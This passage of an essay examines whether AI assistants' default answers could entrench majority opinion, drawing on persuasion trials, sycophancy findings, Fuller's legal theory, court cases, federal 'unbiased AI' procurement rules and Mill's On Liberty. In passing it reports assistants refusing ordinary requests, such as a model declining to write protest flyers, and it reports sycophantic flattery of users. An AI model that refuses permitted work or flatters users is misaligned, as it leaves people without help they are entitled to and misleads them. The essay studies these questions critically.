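This model leaves out everything that pulls people back to their own views, such as their upbringing, their friends and, in the vet's case, the sound of the cows. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) includes such a pull. It models writing style rather than opinion, but the averaging works the same way. Each writer aims for a mixture, taking a share $\lambda$ (lambda) from the assistant and the rest from their own preferred style. With one shared assistant, the differences between writers no longer vanish but settle at $1-\lambda$ of the differences between their preferred styles, so they are half as large if $\lambda$ is 0.5. The simple model is the case where $\lambda$ is 1.

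Personalised assistants preserve more. Suppose each assistant keeps learning from its users' writing, taking a share $\rho$ (rho) of each update from its own user and the rest from everybody. The surviving share of the differences is then

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, this gives 50% when the assistant learns only from the crowd, 75% when two-thirds of what it learns comes from its own user, and 100% when it learns only from that user.

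Thejaswi and colleagues also model why writers conform. Writing like the assistant brings each writer a private reward, such as seeming polished, but makes their writing somewhat less authentic. Writers also benefit from standing out against one another, and those who conform don't consider what the others lose. In one version, everyone moves halfway to the assistant's style, although the group would do best if no one moved. Even writers who hold out are worse off, because there is less variety around them. Mill similarly argues that silencing an opinion robs those who reject it even more than those who hold it. The model doesn't show how large the loss is in practice, because its numbers are illustrative rather than measured from real writers.

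### How much one conversation changes

Persuasion trials give some idea of $w$. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The leading commercial models of the time moved these ratings by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group.

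Talking to GPT-4o had an original effect of about 10 points, and 36% to 42% of it, or roughly 4 points, remained a month later. If we assume that the average person began at 50 and the model argued for 100, the lasting value of $w$ is 4 out of 50, or 0.08. An assistant that is trying to persuade could therefore produce the 0.05 in the example above. An ordinary default isn't meant to persuade, so its effect is probably smaller, and few people discuss milk with an assistant 20 times.

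*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a trial that Lin and colleagues ran on the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The shift reached double figures on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where people presumably had weaker opinions.

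Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two measures aren't equivalent, since someone can feel 3 points warmer towards a candidate and still vote against her. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by testing chatbots and a video advocate in the same experiment. The 30-to-60-second video raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues compared the chatbots' effect of 13.6 points with an estimate of 5.9 points for an advertisement in an earlier study.

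Even this comparison favors the chatbots, which typically wrote about 600 words to each person. It is also weak evidence about television as a source of conformity, because any effect television had on public opinion probably came from years of nightly viewing, and the effect of a single advertisement is a poor measure of that.

AI now outperforms skilled people at persuasion in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. These were the average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100:

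| Persuader | Shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and replying faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters.

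In studies so far, tailoring messages to the individual has added little to their persuasiveness, though many people expect it to be what makes assistants more dangerous than television. In the 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the Hackenburg trial, however, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text. That could again be due to how much information people received. But Chen and colleagues found that instructing a model to rely on information doesn't always help, and that it made GPT-4.1 markedly less persuasive.

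If tailoring adds so little, an assistant can influence people much as a broadcaster does, by giving millions of them the same facts and arguments. The assumption of a single $m$ is then more realistic than it looks, at least when the assistant doesn't change its answers to match the user's opinion.

The spiral of silence depends on what people do, but most trials measure only what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly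 from people who already supported it.

This could give a majority a further advantage. An assistant that encouraged people to act on the accepted view would have more sympathisers to encourage, so the farmers' side might become more vocal without anyone changing his mind. This is only a possibility, because the experiments covered eight causes but did not compare popular ones with unpopular ones.

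In all these trials the researchers told the model what to argue for, and many participants were paid. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that the persuasive effects are unlikely to carry over to society, because most people will keep consuming little political news and AI will tend to reinforce their existing habits. This is a good reason not to estimate the effect on society by multiplying a trial's result by the number of chatbot users. It is less reassuring about the vet's neighbours, who also avoid politics but ask an assistant for help with menus, school projects and speeches.

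### Convergence, expertise or flattery

Whether this helps a majority depends on what the assistant's answers favour, and writers on the subject disagree. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* predicts that people will converge. It argues that schools and books also spread common ways of thinking, but people had to absorb and apply these themselves, whereas a language model writes out the finished reasoning.

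The evidence it reviews is strongest for style. When models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays, the texts became more alike, and it was harder to infer an author's politics, personality or age from them. An earlier version of the paper reports that stylistic variety is already falling on Reddit and in scientific writing. This evidence comes from ordinary life rather than a laboratory, but it concerns how people write, and a conservative whose prose no longer sounds conservative may hold the same opinions as before.

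According to the paper, models' opinions tend towards those of Western, liberal, well-paid and highly educated men, who are a small minority in most countries. These men could still set the prevailing opinion in Mill's sense, but a critic who accepts the paper's account should worry about them rather than the majority.

In a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Dan Williams welcomes language models as "a kind of anti-social media", according to a summary in the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, because their answers lean heavily towards expert opinion. He argues that developers compete to build accurate systems, and that a model can answer a person's odd questions at length without the condescension that makes people resent experts. Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who according to Hvylya called the models an "epistemically converging" technology, one that draws people's pictures of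 reality closer together. Williams also sees the models as an unexpected version of the "intelligence bureaus" that Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which, by Hvylya's account, specialists would assemble facts for citizens and officials.

Williams claims only that this will happen "at the margin". He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in how people get information. The main evidence for his view of chatbots is Burn-Murdoch's finding that all the chatbots he tested nudge people away from extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called his analysis questionable at best by the ordinary standards of social science.

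If Williams is right, a majority that disagrees with the experts will lose influence, which is nearly the opposite of what Mill feared. The vet may not benefit, though, because wanting to end dairy farming is an extreme position in any ordinary survey. An assistant that nudges people away from extremes would nudge him towards his neighbours' views, whether or not anyone had consulted the public about dairy farming.

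This kind of influence probably depends partly on seeming neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the view that academic economists share, after working out for itself what that view was. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. An assistant that repeats what nearly everyone believes is unlikely to seem biased to many people, so one that does this by default should keep most of its persuasive power.

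The last possibility is that assistants mostly flatter. A Mewayz article warns that sycophantic models could reinforce ideologues' delusions. In the algebra above, flattery keeps opinions apart or drives them further apart, so it seems to reduce the risk of a dominant majority opinion. This effect is not trivial, since Anthropic's classifier flagged sycophancy in a quarter of relationship conversations.

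But an assistant that flatters the vet also flatters the farmers, and there are more of them. Each side would become surer of itself, and the vet would still face as many disapproving clients. He might speak up more if his new confidence made him care less about being alone. On Noelle-Neumann's theory, though, he would mainly need to believe that others agree with him, and an assistant's compliment is poor evidence of that.

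Sycophancy also depends on the user expressing an opinion. When the vet says he has doubts, a sycophantic assistant can agree with him, but a neighbour who asks for a week of menus has expressed no view on milk and gets the same default as everyone else. Sycophancy can therefore protect people who have already formed a dissenting opinion, but it does nothing for those who might have formed one. The three accounts may all be true of the same assistant, depending on what its users ask and how much they reveal about themselves.

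### When answers become training data

Some of what assistants write ends up in leaflets, articles and posts, which developers may then collect to train the next model. *The Homogenizing Effect* describes this as a loop that makes a bias in the data persist. Hodel and West's small models deteriorated when they trained on their own output, which shows one way the loop could go wrong.

More surprisingly, Thejaswi and colleagues find that when a shared assistant keeps learning from its users, and all users conform to the same degree, retraining shifts the common standard without further narrowing the differences between users. The standard moves from the developer's starting point to an average of the users' own preferences, with more weight for those who supply more of the text. Applied to opinion, this means that a default chosen by a company could gradually become close to one set by the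 majority, without a vote or a consultation.

When users differ in how much they conform, the stubborn count for more. The shared answer settles at

$$m^*=\frac{\sum_i v_i(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i}{1-\sum_i v_i\lambda_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the opinion that person $i$ would hold without the assistant, $\lambda_i$ is the share that this person takes from the assistant, and $v_i$ is the person's share of the training text. Suppose nine people in ten would put dairy farming at 90 on the scale and take 90% of their opinion from the assistant. The tenth would put it at 10 and takes nothing from the assistant. The average of their own opinions is 82, but the assistant's answer settles at about 48, because the tenth person keeps supplying the same text while the others drift with each new version.

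Noelle-Neumann's hard core could therefore influence a retrained assistant far out of proportion to its size. But real developers filter their data, collect ratings and write rules, all of which could cancel the effect. The calculation also assumes that dissenters publish as much as everyone else. Someone in the vet's position keeps his doubts to himself, so they don't appear in the training text. If everyone who shares his view stays silent, their $v_i$ is zero and the answer settles at 90.

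## Why safeguards on coercive law miss defaults that shape belief

If a country banned women from taking religious vows, the woman of 25 who hopes to enter a convent would have several ways to fight the ban. Nearly all of them work only against orders that people have to obey. An assistant that treats her plan as a probable mistake doesn't order her to do anything, so most of these protections don't apply.

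### What protects people from a bad law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes an imaginary king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight different ways. For example, Rex decides cases without general rules, then keeps his code secret, then publishes one that nobody can understand. Fuller concludes that rules can guide people only if they are general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and if officials apply them as written.

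A ban on vows could meet all eight conditions. The woman could learn from the statute what counted as a vow and how large the fine was before she did anything. If the state acted against her, a prosecutor would have to accuse her of a particular act on a particular day, and she could respond at a hearing. She would have standing, the right to bring a case of her own, and could ask a court to strike down the ban. If the court refused, she could campaign for repeal.

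None of this would make the ban just. Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, objected that a regime could satisfy Fuller's conditions and still be very wicked. But she would know the ban's text, its date and the official responsible for it, so she would have something specific to challenge.

### The same protections against a default

Publishing rules helps only if they are written down. Critics can read the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. But if the caution about convents came from pooled ratings, it exists only as a tendency in the model, and even the developer may not know about it until someone tests for it. Fuller thought laws should be published even if only one citizen in a hundred read them, partly because the public can't criticise rules it can't see. That reason applies to defaults too, but his other worry, that people might unknowingly break a secret law, doesn't, because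 nobody can break a default.

A tendency also has no stated terms. The woman can't look up whether the caution covers widows, monks or a six-month trial stay, or whether it will remain after the next model update. The tendency therefore fails Fuller's conditions of clarity and stability, and his condition that a rule be possible to obey doesn't apply to it.

Fuller's last condition, that officials follow the rules they announce, applies fairly well to AI developers. A developer's published rules are a commitment that outsiders can check. GPT-5.2's refusals to write protest flyers, for instance, look like the kind of lapse he had in mind.

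Unlike a fine, which arrives on a known date, a default influences a person gradually, over many conversations, including some that the person never sees. Refusals are the main exception, because the user notices them at once. This makes them the easiest part of an assistant's behaviour to regulate, even if framing influences people more.

She can get a kind of hearing from the assistant itself. She can argue with it for as long as she likes, and it may well change its answer, which many officials would not do. But the change applies only to that conversation, and her mother's assistant will still start from the old assumption.

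Standing is harder to establish. To sue in an American federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown a clear enough link between the officials' pressure and their alleged harm. Those users at least knew which posts had disappeared. The woman would have to show that an assistant had hardened her parents' opinion, which they would probably say they had reached on their own.

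A developer can withdraw a default in days, far faster than most legislatures can repeal a law. The woman can ask the developer to withdraw it, but no procedure lets her force a decision.

### What American courts can review

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech from governments, not from private companies, a limit known as the state action doctrine. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private non-profit that ran New York's public-access television channels had suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Supreme Court held that running the channels did not make the non-profit part of the state, so the producers had no First Amendment claim. Courts have allowed only narrow exceptions. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), for example, the Court ruled that a company that owned an entire town could not stop a Jehovah's Witness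 from handing out literature there. A widely used assistant is influential, but the company that provides it doesn't run a town, and users can go elsewhere.

Suppose instead that a government runs the assistant. Under the government speech doctrine, a government may take sides when it speaks for itself, a rule repeated in the summary at the head of the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), cattle producers objected to paying a compulsory levy for the "Beef. It's What's for Dinner" advertisements, whose message some of them disagreed with. The Court ruled against them because the message was the government's own. The advertisements credited "America's Beef Producers", and Justice David Souter argued in dissent that a government relying on the doctrine should identify itself as the speaker. The majority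 thought it didn't matter whether the audience realised the government was speaking. By that reasoning, an agriculture department's chatbot could probably tell the vet that there is nothing wrong with milk, and he would have no free speech claim against it.

*Vullo* concerned the line between persuasion and coercion. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2024) recounts that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider how dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, might harm their reputations. Three of them soon settled allegations that they had broken insurance rules, and she and the governor then publicly urged companies to drop the NRA.

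The Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had a plausible claim. Officials may criticise a belief as forcefully as they like, but they may not use state power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression", in the words of Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). She relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had pressured distributors not to carry books it found objectionable, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The rule deliberately protects official persuasion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo* points out that a government could not govern well without being able to argue for its views.

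The NRA's victory brought it no remedy against Vullo. An appeals court then ruled for her because it found that a reasonable official could have thought her conduct lawful, as the NRA (2025) explained in asking the Supreme Court to hear the case again. The Court declined in February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

*Vullo* would matter if an official threatened to investigate a developer unless its assistant discouraged dissent about milk. The developer could sue, but it might decide that changing a few answers was cheaper, much as the insurers preferred to settle. The NRA, however, knew that it had lost its insurers and had lawyers to complain about it. Nobody is in the NRA's position when millions of users get a slightly different answer about dairy farming.

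### How German law differs

German courts apply constitutional values to some private disputes. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. Film companies won a court order stopping him from calling for the boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned the order in 1958, holding that judges must take free expression into account even when both sides are private.

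The same court later used this principle to limit a powerful company. The publisher Axel Springer had told newsagents that it might stop supplying any who sold papers listing East German broadcasts, and the small weekly *Blinkfüer* lost sales. In 1969 the court ruled that Springer had used economic pressure, not just persuasion, and that free speech didn't protect such pressure. In effect, German law limits a dominant company much as *Vullo* limits officials.

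In 2021 Germany's highest civil court applied similar reasoning to Facebook. It held that the company could set rules stricter than the law, but had to tell users when it deleted their posts, warn them before suspending an account, give reasons and let them reply. A similar duty would help the vet if an assistant refused to write his post against milk, but not if it merely treated dairy farming as normal in an answer, because the company would have no deletion or refusal to explain.

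German broadcasting law comes closer to addressing defaults. In 1961 the Constitutional Court struck down a television company that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government had set up. It held that neither the state nor any single group may control broadcasting, and that all significant groups must be able to have their say. This duty concerns the range of opinion on offer, so it doesn't depend on finding an injured viewer. But someone has to decide which groups are significant, and a vet who has told nobody about his doubts doesn't belong to one.

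### The federal "unbiased AI" rules

The United States already has rules about AI defaults, which work through government purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, a model should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

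The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers. But it applies to how suppliers develop a model, so it could also affect the version they sell to those customers.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must obtain from a supplier its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model or system works, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about answers that break the principles, which can be a general inbox. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules and to give their own users a way to report bad answers.

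An agency may ask for more, including the hidden system instructions, the supplier's bias tests and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

The Department of Energy's version, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), covers defaults directly. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the system's "default responses" must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. Suppliers must look for slant with methods such as prompt pairs, which make the same request from opposing sides so that the answers can be compared. If a supplier falls short, the department can send written notice and set a deadline for correction. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of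 the system or end the contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, had more trouble. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), included both of the principles. It also barred systems from refusing government requests because of a company's own policies, and let the government test models against its own benchmarks without having to disclose them. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations called the principles in the second draft undefined and open to political misuse. They feared that developers would alter their models to suit the administration of the day. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to parts of that draft, according to K. Sophie Will's FedScoop report, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

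GSA then cut most of the disputed language. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". It may also now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the problem. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. The law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

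In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects the shorter version to do much less harm, though he thinks an official could still use it to pressure a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that "ideological content" can mean very different things to different people. The executive order still binds agencies, which can still ask suppliers for documents about the principles.

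These rules contain many of the safeguards that Fuller and the courts would look for. The government has published them, the public commented on two drafts of the GSA clause, and OMB's memorandum has an expiry date. By Fuller's standards, they are weakest on clarity. The order gives only one example of an ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and does not explain how to recognise others.

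The supplier gets notice, time to correct mistakes and the right to contest a contract's termination. A civil servant who thinks an assistant's answer is slanted can report it, and a member of the public using an agency's chatbot may find an address for complaints. Neither can demand a decision, because the executive order by its terms creates no right enforceable against the government.

Neutrality is also hardest to test where prevailing opinion is strongest. Officials and suppliers checking for ideology tend to notice other people's more than their own. Somebody would probably report an agriculture department's assistant for attacking dairy farming without being asked, but hardly anyone would see a viewpoint in its including milk in every school menu. Prompt pairs could show whether the assistant helps the vet and the farmer equally with their posts, but a request for a menu has no obvious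 opposite to compare it with.

It is also doubtful that these particular rules reflect a majority's opinion. They come from an elected president, so they are set by a majority in the same sense as legislation and government purchasing. But voters chose the president on many issues at once, and we can't infer from the election how many of them agree with the order's standard for what counts as ideology.

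### A law, a regulated default and a private default

To compare the legal positions in the convent example, suppose one country bans vows, a second requires assistants to discourage them, and in a third a company's assistant discourages them by default.

| | Ban on vows | Law fixing the default | Company's own default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people can read it | In the statute | In the rule, though only tests show how answers change | Sometimes in company rules, often nowhere |
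| Who must obey it | The woman | The developer | Nobody |
| Visible enforcement | A charge or fine | A warning or penalty for the developer | None, except a refusal |
| Who gets notice and a hearing | The woman | The developer | Nobody, as of right |
| Who can sue | The woman | Mainly the developer | Hardly anyone |
| How it ends | Repeal or a court ruling | Repeal, a court ruling or an expiry date | The company changes it |
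| How one person escapes | She leaves or breaks the law | She asks for another view, if the law lets the assistant give one | She asks for another view |

If a law set the default, legal protections would apply, but most of them would belong to the developer. An American developer that objected would have a serious case, because the Supreme Court has treated a platform's choices about what to display as protected expression, though it is unsettled how far that protection covers an assistant's answers. If the developer didn't object, it would have no reason to sue, even if the woman objected strongly.

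### The argument, premise by premise

The case that defaults do more for social tyranny than laws on conduct runs as follows:

1. A majority-set default affects what people believe, while a conduct law controls only what they do.
2. The default works without people noticing.
3. It reaches many people at once.
4. It escapes the review that laws get.
5. An influence with these four features adds more to the power of prevailing opinion over dissenters than a conduct law does.

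Critics of AI usually leave the fifth premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The autocomplete experiments support the claim that assistants can change people's opinions, although the researchers had told those models which side to take. The second half of the premise, that coercive law doesn't shape belief, is much weaker, because laws on conduct also affect what people see as normal. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found in 2017 that after the US Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage, Americans thought more of their fellow citizens supported it, but their own attitudes stayed the same. In 2019 Eugene Ofosu and colleagues found that anti-gay bias fell faster in states after they legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in states where only the federal ruling had made it legal. Both studies concern legal changes that widened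 freedom, so a ban may work differently.

Tankard and Paluck's result still suggests that the law may do more to silence the vet, while the assistant's default may do more to change his mind. A law is public, so it can keep dissenters quiet, as a news bulletin can. An assistant's private answer is less able to do that, but it gives people reasons and ready-made sentences.

Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, draws a closer parallel between coercive government and AI, arguing that autocratic politics and generative AI both make people passive and deferential. She quotes the historian Timothy Snyder's remark that most of authoritarianism's power "is freely given". But the autocrats she describes repress the press as well as conduct, so their success is weaker evidence about a law that leaves people free to speak.

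People often fail to notice a slant, and warnings did not protect participants in the autocomplete experiments. A new law is much more visible, since it can hardly deter people who haven't heard of it. But people can stop noticing an old law. If convents had been banned for a century, few young women would think of entering one or wonder why they hadn't. The contrast between defaults and laws is therefore strongest when the law is recent or disputed.

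The premise about reach, stated this simply, doesn't distinguish laws from defaults, because a national law covers everyone in the country and no assistant has that many users. They differ in how often, and on what occasions, they affect people. A ban on vows would directly affect the few hundred women a year who wanted to take them, while the default could reach their parents, friends and teachers, and girls of 14 writing school essays about medieval nuns. The higher refusal rates for criticism of governments that punish their critics suggest that defaults also cross borders. Revised this way, the premise is plausible, and it resembles Mill's point that opinion extends to more of life than law does.

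The premise about review is the strongest of the four factual premises when a company sets a default alone, but it is only partly true when the law fixes the default, as the federal rules show. Competition and publicity also constrain companies to some extent. Without any court order, Anthropic's models came to refuse far fewer controversial requests. But customers mostly push a company towards answers that most of them like, so competition does not reliably protect the woman or the vet.

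**The fifth premise.** A bad default can last longer if it escapes review, but that doesn't make it more persuasive, so the fourth premise matters only if the default has some influence to begin with. The same is true of reach, because a tiny influence on millions of people could amount to less than a strong one on thousands. Suppose a ban silences 2,000 people who would otherwise have spoken for convents, while a default reaches 10 million people and silences one in 10,000 of them. The ban has silenced twice as many. If the default instead silences one in 1,000, it has silenced five times as many as the ban. These numbers are invented, but they show that the four features aren't enough to compare a default with a ban without an estimate of how much the default changes each person.

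### Prison and the one-sentence escape

The most natural objection is that prison is worse than a nudge, and for the woman it certainly is. If she took vows despite the ban and refused to pay the fine, she could be jailed, which no assistant can do to her. But harsh treatment doesn't always strengthen opinion's hold over dissenters in general. A trial would give her supporters a name, a date and a grievance, and the default would give them none of these.

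Mill compared legal penalties with social stigma in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He describes a man in Cornwall who was sentenced to 21 months in prison in 1857 for offensive words about Christianity. Even so, Mill thought that "the chief mischief of the legal penalties is that they strengthen the social stigma". This supports the view that stigma matters most, but it also counts against separating the two, because the law helped keep the stigma strong. His example is a law against speech, but a criminal record under other kinds of law can also bring disgrace.

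In the same passage, Mill writes that merely social intolerance "kills no one, roots out no opinions", and only leads people to hide them. An assistant might go further and prevent a dissenting opinion from forming, if it persuades someone while they only have a doubt.

The argument overlooks another way that a ban on conduct can damage belief. Mill wanted different "experiments of living" because people learn what a way of life is worth by seeing others try it. If the law closes the convents, the next young woman can read about them but can't visit one or talk to a nun who is happy there. An assistant that discourages her leaves the convents open, so she can still do both. The loss of such examples is a strong reason to doubt that a law restricting only conduct has no effect on thought.

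The other objection is that a user can override a default with one sentence, such as the woman's request for a spiritual director's view, while nobody can override a criminal law that way. The Energy Department's clause allows this by making an exception to its neutrality rule when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A harsher law could forbid assistants to make the case for convents even on request, but that would restrict speech as well as set a default.

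The objection is very strong for someone who already knows what she wants to hear. It is weaker for the girl writing about medieval nuns, who has no reason to suspect that the answer has left anything out. And the woman can change only the answers she receives. Her parents and friends will keep asking their own assistants about her plans, and she can't add her sentence to their conversations.

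## Giving the strongest opposing case by default

A developer could add that sentence for everybody. With an opposing-case default, an assistant gives the strongest case against the favoured view without being asked, so the woman's parents would hear the case for religious life whenever they asked about her plans. The second chapter of *On Liberty* provides most of the argument for this default, but it also sets a standard that an assistant may not be able to meet.

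### What people lose when nobody disagrees

Mill argues that a society that never hears an unpopular opinion may be missing a truth. People who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false are treating their own certainty as absolute, yet people in every age have held opinions that later generations found absurd. Mill still wants people to act on their beliefs. They may presume that an opinion is true if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but they may not assume it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it.

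Mill thinks the prevailing and dissenting opinions more often "share the truth between them". His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thinks the admirers were closer to the truth, but that Rousseau saw a value in simple living that they had missed. On the great political questions, such as property against equality, Mill would encourage the minority opinion as well as tolerate it, because it represents neglected interests.

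Even if the prevailing opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. Mill describes Christians who sincerely revere the saying that the poor are blessed but never think of acting on it. He also expected unchallenged beliefs to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument".

Psychologists later found something like this. In 1961 William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested truisms that their participants had hardly ever heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Belief in them averaged 12.6 on a 15-point scale, but fell to 6.6 after people read an attack on them. It fell to 7.4 among people who had first studied arguments for the truism, but only to 10.3 among those who had first studied some objections and their refutations.

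Mill's warning about infallibility applies only loosely to an assistant, which rarely prevents anyone from hearing an opinion. His other arguments fit better because they concern what people hear. He thought the "quiet suppression of half" of the truth was worse than a violent conflict between its parts. He also complained that someone who learns only from teachers and books does not have to hear both sides, and most people who learn from an assistant don't have to either.

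Mill accepted that people would gradually stop disputing more and more questions, and welcomed this where they had found the truth. But he wanted teachers to replace the lost opponents with "some contrivance" that would make the difficulties of a question as vivid as a determined opponent could. He thought Socrates' questioning had once done this, and that the formal disputations of medieval schools had done it less well. An AI assistant that gives the strongest opposing case by default would be a contrivance of the same kind.

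### Whether the opponent has to believe it

Mill thought a person must hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost for them. He did not think it enough to hear them from one's own teachers, who state them in their own way and attach their own refutations. *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* (Blasi, 2024) lists the need to hear arguments from believers among the ideas that gave Mill's essay its influence, but notes that the modern contest for attention may make his demand for sincerity seem dated.

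An assistant fails this requirement, by its developer's own account. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know do not directly express the speaker's views. It counts counterarguments and persuasive essays that a user requests as performative. The assistant could give the vet an eloquent case against dairy farming and then argue for dairy farming in its next conversation.

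How much this matters depends on what belief adds. Believers usually know the best arguments for their view and try hard to win, but a capable model can match them on both counts, and models have already out-argued elite debaters. A believer is also evidence that a sensible person can hold the view and live by it. If the vet met a farmer who had given up his herd out of concern for the calves, he would have that evidence as well as the farmer's arguments.

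A 2001 experiment suggests that sincerity makes a difference. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people playing devil's advocate in a group with people who really disagreed with it. Genuine dissent stimulated the others' thinking more than any of three versions of the role-play. The experiment studied people arguing with each other, so the result may not carry over to a machine that people don't expect to have beliefs.

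When an important truth has no opponents, Mill says people must imagine some, as a second best, and supply them with the strongest arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". The vet's town probably has opponents of dairy farming, but they keep quiet, so for him it is much as if there were none. An assistant can do better than impersonate opponents by quoting people who hold the view and saying where to find them. That would bring the woman's parents closer to a real nun than any speech an assistant composed on her behalf.

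### Choices a designer would have to make

It would be absurd for assistants to give the opposing case on every question, including settled ones such as the boiling point of ethanol. They could instead give it only on request, and Anthropic already wants Claude to provide the best case for most viewpoints "if asked to do so". But people seldom ask for arguments they don't know they're missing, and their questions tend to favor the views they already hold. In 2024 Nikhil Sharma and colleagues found that people searching for information asked more one-sided questions of a conversational system built on a language model than of an ordinary search engine. The remaining option is to give the opposing case by default only on contested questions, which requires someone to decide which questions are contested.

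Counting dissenters is a poor way to decide when an assistant should give the opposing case. Suppose 3% of a country thinks dairy farming is wrong. A rule that applied only where at least a fifth of people dissented would cover immigration and abortion, where people have already heard both sides, but not dairy farming. Anthropic's rule that Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus has a similar weakness, because there is nearly a consensus on dairy farming, and Mill thought opposition most necessary where opinion had settled. A better test might be whether some informed people still reject the majority's view after hearing the case for it. That test would include the vet and the nun, but someone would have to judge who is informed.

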